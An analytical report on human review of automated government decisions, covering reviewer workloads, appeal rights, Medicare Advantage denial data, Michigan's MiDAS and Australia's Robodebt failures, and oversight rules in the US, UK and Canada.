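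Managers also need to know when reviewers have reached their limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the research organisation Gradient Institute, proposes setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers, rather than let the excess through without review. The proposal does allow automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions from the start.

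They do not suggest any numbers. The time available at the example agency would limit each reviewer to 125 ordinary cases a week, or 83 of the harder cases that take 18 minutes each. The limits may need to be lower if reviewers tire before they run out of hours. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers at their normal load on past cases where someone with plenty of time has already established the right answer. The agency could repeat the test at several loads to find the point at which reviewers start to miss more errors.

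The report also lists measures to track:

- the age of the queue
- approvals per hour
- the time reviewers spend on each case
- the escalation rate
- the override rate
- the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch

Managers should look at queue length together with time spent per case, escalation rate and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If the queue stays short while the other three fall, reviewers are keeping up by looking less closely at each case.

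Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow or reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect. At the agency, a specialist could hold one type of letter for a day while the owner investigates. Their proposals are for systems of AI agents, where a delay may do little harm. Delays at a benefit agency leave people without rent money, so the agency should make provisional payments during any delay.

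### What a request for review must lead to

When an organisation checks fewer decisions in advance, appeals become the main route to human review. People in the UK can then rely on their right to human intervention, which spot checks can't replace. The organisation must respond within one month. It can extend this to three months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month.

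The ICO says the reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and should consider any new evidence from the person affected. The rent claimant therefore has a better chance than she had before the refusal, because she can send her payslips. If a caseworker approved the refusal, someone else should handle the appeal.

With good routing, the agency issues 352 wrong decisions each week, 160 of them from files that nobody opened. The people in those 160 cases can use the data protection right to human intervention. In the other 192, a reviewer missed the mistake. If that review was meaningful, the right does not apply, and those people need another route, such as an ordinary benefit appeal. An agency that offers only the legal minimum for automated decisions could therefore exclude more than half of the people it has wronged.

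If one in ten of the 352 people with wrong decisions appeals, staff will see 35 of those decisions again. At the usual catch rate they will correct about 25, perhaps more because claimants can point to the mistake. At least 317 people will still have the wrong result.

In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This seems looser than the UK right, because staff might supervise software that handles thousands of complaints without opening each one. A platform that relies on language models for moderation could probably also use them to sort complaints and draft replies.

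Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate varies widely between platforms. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 that YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided and the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%. These figures can't show which company made more mistakes without information about who complained and about what.

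Very few users took their complaints to an outside body. Maynard counts about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints decided, and 85.5% of the outside rulings went against the platform. Some of those rulings were probably default decisions made without anyone seeing the post.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Some of the best data on how few people appeal comes from Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older people, and often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed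 denials. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest data, in which 67% of appealed denials were overturned in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so it does not show that appeals became less successful. The rules behind the new data also don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so the 2024 data remain the better guide to how many people appeal.

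In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. The success rate of appeals can overstate the error rate across all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor. Applying that success rate to every denial would give an error rate above 80%, while counting every unappealed denial as correct would give about 6%.

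Federal inspectors had doctors examine a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13% of about 12,300 denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*. The comparison is rough because the sample covered 15 large insurers and the appeal figures cover the whole programme, but neither way of estimating wrongful denials from appeals came close to 13%.

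A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked necessary documents. But insurers sometimes blamed missing documents when the patient's existing records were sufficient, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*.

Appeals can still help identify which types of decision need checking. For admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and insurers overturned 95% of those, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. For one contractor, naviHealth, the overturn rate was 97%. ASHE reported lower rates for long-term care hospitals (36%) and inpatient rehabilitation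 (43%). An organisation that finds a rate of 95% in one type of case should recheck each denial of that type before issuing it and review a random sample of the denials nobody appealed. The ICO likewise treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a process is working well. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation over the Child Benefit suspensions had stayed low. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. But it had also handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, so many people who sought help evidently never made a formal complaint.

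Organisations can make the later stages of appeal easier to reach by sending cases there automatically. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two other parts of US health insurance that lack this rule. KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of an outside check makes insurers look harder at first appeals. The gap could have other causes, because the programmes cover different patients. The rule also helps people who would otherwise give up after one rejection.

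### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots make it easier to write an appeal, which could help people who struggle with official letters but also add to reviewers' work. There is only weak evidence that chatbots have already increased the number of appeals. The ICO has published guidance on AI-written requests for access to personal data, which suggests that organisations find them difficult to handle. However, the National Law Review's summary of the guidance includes no count of these requests, and an access request is not an appeal. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed barely changed, from 11.7% in 2023 to 11.5% in 2024, and the platforms' complaint totals for 2025 do not show which complaints were written with AI.

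The agency can still plan for an increase in appeals. Suppose 150 people a week appeal, including those whose refusals were correct, and each appeal takes 30 minutes. That is 75 hours a week, or 5% of the team's time. If appeals tripled, they would take 15%, and the agency would probably cut advance review to free up that time because appeals have a legal deadline.

Under the ICO's guidance, an access request written with AI is still valid and is not automatically complex, and its length alone may not justify extra time. If the regulator takes the same view of appeals, the agency will not be able to delay an appeal because a chatbot made it ten pages long. A short form where people state which fact is wrong and what evidence shows it could help both sides, as long as the agency still accepts appeals in other formats.

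The Digital Services Act also lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and an assessment of the individual case. Maynard calculates that platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, with YouTube accounting for about 1.52 million. The rule saves reviewers' time, but someone whose earlier complaints were unfounded may later have a valid one. A benefit agency would do better to group repeated appeals about the same decision and answer them together.

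If the rent claimant sends in her payslips and wins her appeal, that should also prompt a review of similar past decisions, so that people who never appealed get the same correction.

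## Two failures: fraud findings in Michigan and welfare debts in Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency had to re-examine more than 60,000 past decisions in this way. Between 2013 and 2015 it used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had cheated to get benefits, and most of the fraud findings were overturned on review. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019, according to Mortgage Business. Both systems compared benefit records with earnings records, as the software in the rent case does. Both also treated earnings from one part of a period as if they were spread evenly across it.

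### Michigan's staff cuts

In August 2012 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had about 1,200 workers and planned to lay off as many as 400. The state blamed a drop in federal funding, which fell because caseloads had halved since 2009 (Associated Press, *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off*, 2012). The agency's director later defended its decision not to send anyone to some fraud hearings. He told state senators that the October cut had left 800 employees and removed 20 people whose main job was to attend hearings (Associated Press, 2013).

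The agency lost a third of its staff after its caseload had halved, so these figures don't prove that it had too few people for its claims. But service was already poor. Michigan Public (2012) reported that one examiner who lost his job had to call 15 times about his own claim before anybody answered.

According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency began developing MiDAS in 2011, before the layoffs, and started using it on 1 October 2013. So the agency did not automate simply to fill the gap left by the cuts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* reports that a contractor on the project, CSG Government Solutions, recommended automation to reverse a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh on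 claimants. That reluctance had worked as a check on fraud findings.

### How the software found fraud

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional misstatement or omission. MiDAS checked for overpayments by comparing claims with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software divided them equally among the 13 weeks. Somebody who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

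The software sent a questionnaire to decide whether the person had lied. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers to the second question was "I needed the money". The software found fraud if claimants chose that answer, even if they had denied any intent to mislead, or if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 by post. It searched six years of old claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to check their accounts. After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times as much, and interest of 1% a month. It could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

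Bridge Magazine describes the case of Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407.13 in early 2014 before he was laid off, and nothing for the rest of the quarter. According to a lawsuit, MiDAS spread those wages over the whole quarter. That works out to about $724 a week, including the weeks when he had no work. In December he received a letter demanding nearly $13,000. He had his pay stubs and layoff notice and went to an agency office three times, but the three employees he spoke to told him to fill in paperwork that somebody might look at. The state took a tax refund of about $8,500 but eventually returned his money.

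Fraud cases in Michigan rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015. The software was creating work for an agency that had recently lost a third of its staff.

Missing evidence caused some of the errors. Records suggest that the agency lost or corrupted data when it moved from its old computer system, and MiDAS could not read documents that claimants faxed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. One landscaping worker correctly told the agency that he had quit his job, but the agency still accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

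### Sixteen months of warnings

The judge in the landscaper's case blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges soon found similar faults. In 2014, agency employees told Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that the software's decisions were a problem and that their efforts to address it inside the agency were making no progress.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees used to find fraud, but that nobody acted on his advice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that the record doesn't show which of two directors received it. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17 (2016).

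The director turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that the agency had broken federal law, partly because it had found intentional fraud without any employee assessing the claimant's intent.

### What the second look found

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The results cover fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

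| Original decision | Findings re-decided | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for the automated findings comes from an earlier check of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies that rate to nearly 40,000 people, but the completed review found an error rate of 85% for a group of about that size. The 44% should therefore be compared with the 85%.

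Even that comparison doesn't show how many errors the investigators prevented, because the two groups contained different kinds of cases. In the second group, agency staff had been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so that group probably contained fewer people who had never replied to a questionnaire. The examiners who re-decided the cases overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, so the first group would probably have had a higher reversal rate even if the investigators had prevented no errors.

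It is also unclear which decisions were automated. In the table, 64% of the findings are in the computer-decided group, but during a lawsuit the agency estimated that only about 14.8% might count as automatic under the claimants' lawyers' definition. MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage of a case. In one man's file, an employee opened the cases and "batch" moved them from awaiting a decision to closed about four hours later, but an employee swore that she had decided them.

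In most of the reversed cases, claimants had not intended to commit fraud but had received money they were not entitled to, so a reversal also doesn't mean that the person owed nothing.

The 44% is more useful as evidence about light review. Staff who made fraud findings applied the same decision trees as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, about halfway through re-deciding the cases staff had been involved in, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. Of those reversals, 72% involved wages the agency had averaged over a quarter, which is about 4,950 cases, or one in three of those re-decided. Some of these people may have worked while claiming, because the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often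 didn't. But an investigator who starts from the averaged wages will usually confirm whatever the software found.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned new information. Investigators with more time might have learned it before accusing the claimant.

Only about 7% of the fraud findings had gone through an appeal. The state auditor found that judges affirmed fraud in 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), while the agency's review later upheld about 30% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The figures may cover slightly different periods. Appeals overstated the error rate, as in Medicare Advantage, though by much less, and a manager who took the appeal results as a warning in 2014 would have been right.

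### What Michigan repaid

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action over the seizures began in 2015, but Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages (State of Michigan, 2022). The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October (Michigan Public, 2022), and a court approved it in late January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

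Claimants did worse in a separate federal case. The judge refused to let them sue as a class, partly because the amount of human input had varied from case to case. That input had protected few people from false findings. The appeal court later held that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeal procedures in the four remaining claims were unlawful.

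### How Australia raised its debts

For years before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records. A mismatch did not create a debt by itself. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and a compliance officer reviewed each one, according to an account on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

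The government proposed Robodebt as a budget measure in 2015, began with pilots, and moved it to an online platform in September 2016. In the weeks before Christmas that year, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. At the example agency's pace, at which three reviewers could handle 20,000 files a year, reviewing 20,000 a week would take 160 reviewers. An officer who had to obtain payslips from employers would take far longer over each file.

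The department passed that work to the recipients, telling them about the mismatch and leaving them to produce the evidence to disprove it. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so somebody might need payslips from a casual job they had left five years earlier. People who did not respond could hear from debt collectors, and the government could take their tax refunds.

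If the department lacked details of when people had earned their money, it relied heavily on income averaging. It divided a year's earnings equally among 26 fortnights, although a person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman works for the first half of the tax year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, then stops to study and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

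| Each fortnight while she is claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$400 |
| Benefit she appears to be due | A$500 | A$100 |

The department correctly paid her A$6,500 in total. Averaging makes it look as though she was entitled to only A$1,300 and owes A$5,200. The Conversation describes a real recipient who also worked full-time for six months and then studied. It adds that about 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

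Averaging can also hide real overpayments, so it wasn't a reliable way to recover public money. Suppose someone claims benefits all year and earns nothing one fortnight and A$400 the next. Under the same rules, they should lose A$100 of benefit every second fortnight. But their average income is A$200 a fortnight, so averaging shows no reduction.

### Why Robodebt continued

Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In the meantime, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent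 reform* recounts. A tribunal win could clear one person's debt, but the department kept using the method against others.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. She also remarked that there seemed to have been little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

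The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it settled with the scheme's victims for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). It had raised A$1.73 billion in debts but had not collected all of them.

### Where review broke down in each scheme

Before automation, the need for staff limited how many accusations either government could make. Australia's officers could review only so many files, and Michigan's were reluctant to find fraud. Software removed both limits, but neither government added people to handle the extra disputes. Michigan had cut its staff a year earlier, whereas Australia's problem was mainly the rise in volume.

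Both systems let cases bypass human review. Australia had used data mismatches to choose the most promising files for an officer to review, but later began using the mismatches themselves as grounds to demand money. In Michigan, a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire could lead to a fraud finding that nobody had checked.

Michigan's reviewers had too narrow a task to find many of the errors, because they followed decision trees that set what to conclude from an averaged wage or a missing reply. Australia made recipients, instead of trained officers, responsible for the most useful part of the task, which was finding out what somebody had earned in each fortnight. Services Australia lists a "Manual Intervention" programme among Robodebt's stages, so staff apparently handled some cases, but their involvement did not make averaging lawful.

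A small quality sample could have exposed the problem in Michigan within weeks. If 85% of fraud findings could not be upheld, re-deciding ten chosen at random would identify eight or nine of these on average. The reviewers, however, would have needed weekly wages from employers. If they had applied the agency's own decision trees, they would have agreed with the software. The federal audits described earlier would not have replaced this sample, because they cover benefit payments and refusals, not fraud findings.

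Some people won their appeals under both schemes, but neither scheme had a reliable way for a successful appeal to change the method. Michigan's judges and Australia's tribunal members could overturn individual decisions, but the software kept running. Michigan's staff eventually persuaded their director to switch off automatic fraud decisions, more than a year after some of them had warned about the problem.

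### What more reviewers could have fixed

Extra staff would have helped with some of these faults but not with others.

| Fault | Would more reviewers have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Michigan's software could not read faxed evidence | Yes, if they opened the documents before deciding |
| Claimants never saw the questionnaire | Partly, by telephoning people who hadn't replied |
| Michigan treated silence as proof of fraud | No, unless they could refuse to make the finding |
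| Both schemes relied on averaged earnings | Only if they replaced the average with actual pay |
| Australia had no legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone | No |

The staff cuts in Michigan probably made the first two faults worse and left people like Grifka with nobody able to help. But he did reach three employees, and he had the right documents with him. He needed one person with the authority to read them and cancel the debt, and restoring all 400 jobs would not have given anyone that authority.

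Bad rules explain more of the harm in both places than reduced staffing does, and changing them would have needed few extra staff. Michigan could have programmed MiDAS to leave a case open when someone did not reply. Australia could have refused to raise a debt until it had evidence of earnings in each fortnight. That would have taken much more staff time per debt, but a department without extra officers would have had to pursue fewer debts.

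The federal judge in Michigan reached much the same conclusion. He saw nothing inherently wrong with averaging wages to investigate a possible overpayment, but held that a fraud finding based on nothing else was "neither fair nor impartial". An agency can therefore use an average to choose which files a person reviews. If it has only enough staff to review a tenth of those files, it should treat the rest as unproven suspicions and send no bills for them.

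## Who decides how much review is enough

Senior managers determine how much staff can do for someone like Kevin Grifka, whose visits to Michigan's unemployment agency didn't help him. They decide how many wrong decisions to accept, which cases a person reviews, when to stop the software, and how many reviewers to employ. If nobody decides how many wrong decisions to accept, the organisation still makes them, at a rate no one has agreed to.

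### Four decisions and their owners

| Decision | Who could own it at the example agency | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong decisions to accept | Chief executive, with the board's agreement | How many people have a wrong result after review, and how badly it hurts them |
| Which cases a person opens | Head of casework | How many of the unopened decisions are wrong |
| When to stop the software | The system's owner | Patterns in corrections, samples and appeals |
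| How many reviewers to employ | Chief executive, after hearing from the head of casework | What the remaining staff could review, and how many errors they would catch |

The chief executive should decide both the acceptable number of errors and the number of reviewers, because a staff cut changes the number of errors left uncorrected. In theory, the team of 160 leaves 240 wrong decisions uncorrected each week, while 60 reviewers with good routing leave 352. Whoever approves the cut accepts another 112 wrong decisions a week, or about 5,800 a year.

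Dropping 12,500 reviews a week at £8 each saves £100,000, or about £890 for each extra wrong result. If those errors do more than £890 of harm on average, claimants lose more than the agency saves. A finance director can propose the cut but shouldn't approve it alone, because the saving appears in the agency's accounts but most of the harm doesn't.

Australia puts some of this ownership into law. Legislation that allows automated decisions must nominate a person, by position, with ultimate responsibility for them, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). That person is usually a minister or the head of the agency, and the law typically treats them as having made each decision. The 2025 edition adds that legislation must specify who may authorise the system, and usually specifies who controls it. These rules make clear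 who is responsible, but a minister who is legally responsible for a million decisions may know nothing about how staff review them.

### Checking a staff cut before making it

The example agency can learn much of what a staff cut would do while it still has 160 reviewers. The check set out here, which is not an established standard, combines the capacity calculations, load tests and trial methods described earlier with parts of a US rule on staff cuts.

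The agency first recalculates its capacity, counting only the hours left after absences and reviewers' other work. A tenth of the team is away at any time. Quality samples, seeded errors and double reviews take 167 hours a week, and appeals take 75. Escalating one case in 20 to a specialist for half an hour raises the average time per case from 12 minutes to 13.5.

| Each week | 160 reviewers | 60 reviewers |
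|---|---|---|
| Review hours on paper | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Hours with a tenth of the team away | 3,600 | 1,350 |
| Hours left after testing and appeals | 3,358 | 1,108 |
| Cases the team can review | 14,900 | 4,900 |
| Share of all decisions | 75% | 25% |

The cut removes 62.5% of the reviewers but 67% of the reviews, because testing and appeals take roughly the same hours whatever the size of the team. The agency can no longer review all of its 6,000 weekly refusals, although the simpler estimate of 7,500 cases suggested it could. Reviewing every refusal would take 71 reviewers, or 98 if refusals take 18 minutes each, like the harder half of the agency's work.

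Next, the agency tests whether reviewers would still catch 70% of errors under the new arrangements. Because routing will send reviewers harder files, the agency should test them on that mix of cases, with seeded errors, at the planned pace. If they catch only 60%, the agency has to plan for that rate or allow more time per case.

The head of casework then writes down which cases the smaller team will open and what happens when too many arrive. With 60 reviewers, at least 1,100 refusals a week would go out without a reviewer opening the case. The rule might require reviewers to open every refusal that could make somebody lose their home, and let the refusals that would do the least harm go out unopened.

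The agency also lists who can decide each type of case without the software and marks those who would leave. Temporary workers may not be able to replace them, as HMRC found with its payroll check. If the only two people who understand irregular payrolls are among the 100 leaving, the agency needs to keep them or have them train others before they go.

For the trial, the agency randomly assigns a fifth of its claims to 12 reviewers, a fifth of the planned team, and leaves the rest with the other 148. After 13 weeks, the 12 will have seen about 380 seeded errors, enough to measure their catch rate to within about five percentage points. Experienced caseworkers re-decide a random sample of claims from both groups, including claims no reviewer opened, to compare the errors that remain. Some people in the trial will be wrongly refused where a reviewer would previously have caught the error, so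 the agency should pay them provisionally if they appeal.

Before the trial begins, the chief executive signs a list of results that would reverse the cut. The list might include a catch rate below 65%, an error rate above 2% in unopened files, a wait of more than five working days, or any type of claim that no remaining reviewer can decide. If the true catch rate were still 70%, the measured rate would fall below 65% by chance in fewer than one trial in 50.

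The agency has to be able to reverse the cuts in practice. Once it has dismissed 100 people, it can't recover their knowledge by advertising for replacements. It should therefore cut in stages and keep the money for the posts until it has the results.

These figures are a reason not to go straight from 160 reviewers to 60. If the agency first cut to 100, it would probably still have enough reviewers to check every refusal, even at 18 minutes each. It could then measure how long these reviews actually take before deciding whether 71 reviewers would be enough. If the chief executive still wants 60, she would have to accept in writing that some refusals will go out without review.

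### A US rule on staff cuts

The US food-stamp programme, SNAP, already requires part of this check. States must notify the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), the federal body that oversees SNAP, at least 120 days before they start a major change. Under the regulation, *Major changes in program design* (eCFR), major changes include relying substantially more on automation for work that civil servants did. They also include cutting the civil servants who certify applicants by more than 5% in a year or 8% over two years. Under these thresholds, the example agency would have to give notice if it planned to lose nine of its 160 reviewers in a year.

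The state has to predict how the change will affect payment errors, wrongful denials, waiting times and access for groups such as older and disabled people. It must describe any pilot, the training for caseworkers, and its backup plans in case the change causes significant problems. Each quarter, it then sends FNS month-by-month figures, from the quarter before the change until a year after it is fully in place. If the change harms access or accuracy, FNS may require a formal plan to correct it. A state that doesn't report can lose federal money for its administrative costs.

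However, the state doesn't need FNS's approval, so it can make a cut even when it has accurately predicted harm. The routine figures also include denials and delays but not how many denials were wrong, although FNS may require extra case reviews. The notice period is still valuable because FNS receives the state's forecast before staff leave and can compare it with what happens. A 2026 Federal Register notice shows that the reporting, including on staff cuts, is still in use.

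### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal departments use a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide how much human involvement an automated system needs. It places the system on one of four levels. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may decide alone at Levels I and II. A person must make the final decision at Level III, where the effects are serious and often hard to reverse, and at Level IV, where they are often irreversible. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

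The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* confirms.

The scoring can weaken that protection. A department answers 65 questions about risk, and a score of 51% or more puts the system at Level III. It then answers 41 questions about safeguards such as data quality, privacy and appeals. If it gets at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% would drop to about 47%, which is Level II, where no person has to decide. The safeguards may be worth having, but an audit trail, for example, won't stop a wrong refusal from being sent.

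Canada's directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That makes it harder to avoid than the UK rules on solely automated decisions, because a department can't escape it by adding a token reviewer. But the directive has no rule on how long the officer should spend on a case. Departments must update their assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change, but the assessment tool's instructions include nothing about a cut in reviewers. A department could probably halve the number of officers making Level III decisions without having to reassess the system straight away.

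### Who may decide a benefit claim in the US

US merit-staffing rules restrict who can decide some benefit claims. In 1939, after complaints that states were appointing incompetent people for political reasons, Congress required states to hire on merit for programmes such as unemployment insurance. Later standards also protect these employees from pressure to serve a political party. According to Ho and colleagues, the rules now limit automation too. In 2021, for example, the US Department of Labor said that merit-hired employees, not automated systems, must decide whether someone was overpaid or committed fraud. This requirement would have ruled out MiDAS's automatic findings.

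Ho and colleagues argue that the same rules obstruct useful tools, partly because federal guidance is contradictory. A 2012 handbook allows software to decide some questions when the facts lead to only one conclusion, while the 2021 guidance seems to reserve every eligibility decision for staff. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. Many states chose to meet federal deadlines and risked breaking the staffing rules.

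Merit hiring doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Barely half of states meet federal quality guidelines for deciding unemployment claims, and 45% of SNAP denials are improper, counting those made without adequate notice. Ho and colleagues also criticise some agencies' view that the rules require a civil servant to make the final decision on every case. They think this reduces staff to checking the output of software they don't understand, and relieves agencies of pressure to improve the software.

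Under this proposal, staff would test systems before launch, audit random decisions, and handle complex cases and appeals. Software could take on more routine work wherever an evaluation showed that people made better decisions with it than without it. In the proposal's hypothetical example, staff are wrong 15% of the time with a fraud tool and 25% of the time without it.

They are right that agencies should measure the alternatives, since an agency can't tell how well a person decides just from a rule that a person must decide. But they also want to treat a better average result as proof that the facts "lead to only one conclusion", which is too broad a reading of the phrase. A tool could improve accuracy overall and still lead staff to refuse everyone whose employer entered two months' pay together. The staff who test the software would also have to keep deciding ordinary claims themselves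 to maintain their skills.

### Legal advice for London councils

In the UK, the regulator relies heavily on organisations' own records, such as override logs and the error rate they have said they will accept. An auditor can compare the results with that rate.

LOTI and Shoosmiths examined what data protection law means for London's councils and concluded that organisations have an active duty to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. A flawed review might technically meet the rules on automated decisions but still breach the wider duty to show compliance. Their report is a legal analysis, so it doesn't show how well councils' reviewers perform.

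LOTI put four situations to the lawyers. The rules on solely automated decisions do not directly apply when an officer gives feedback to train a model, or when a board chooses which tool to buy. They may apply when an officer corrects the tool's output in a resident's case. A resident may also tell the council that an output is wrong without realising that this could be a legal request for review, so the council has to work out which right applies. A council that leaves this to its ordinary complaints desk may miss the legal deadline.

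According to LOTI and Shoosmiths, the ICO found no concerns in 2023 about automated decisions on benefits and housing, largely because it found none that were made without human involvement. This is only limited reassurance, because human involvement can be as slight as it was in the ICO's recruitment cases.

### What records and audits can reveal

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
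|---|---|---|
| Case records | Which documents a reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether she considered them properly |
| Reports to the board | Changes in coverage, waiting times and catch rate | Faults in small groups of cases, hidden by averages |
| Expert review before launch | Problems in the software's design and data | How reviewers behave once they are busy |
| Independent audit | Errors that both software and reviewers missed | Faults that began after the audit |

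A board that sees only the backlog and the override rate could mistake hurried approval for efficiency. It should also see an estimate of how many people were left with a wrong result, the margin of error for that estimate, and separate figures for the most serious types of case. Managers need more detail than the board. The amendments proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems.

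Canada also requires outside experts to review systems at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Departments must publish the review or a summary before the system starts. Because the experts finish their work before launch, they can't tell whether a later staff cut has led to rubber-stamping.

An independent auditor should come back after any large staffing cut, choose cases at random and decide them using evidence the auditor has gathered. The auditor should report directly to the board, not to the managers who made the cut.

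### What suppliers have to provide

An auditor can do little if the software's supplier withholds information. Canada's directive keeps the government's right to test suppliers' software and to let outsiders audit it. UK law doesn't require this transparency from AI suppliers, so LOTI and Shoosmiths advise public bodies to require it in their contracts. They cite a 2020 appeal court ruling on police facial recognition. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details that would have allowed tests for bias. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that it left the police unable to meet their own equality duty.

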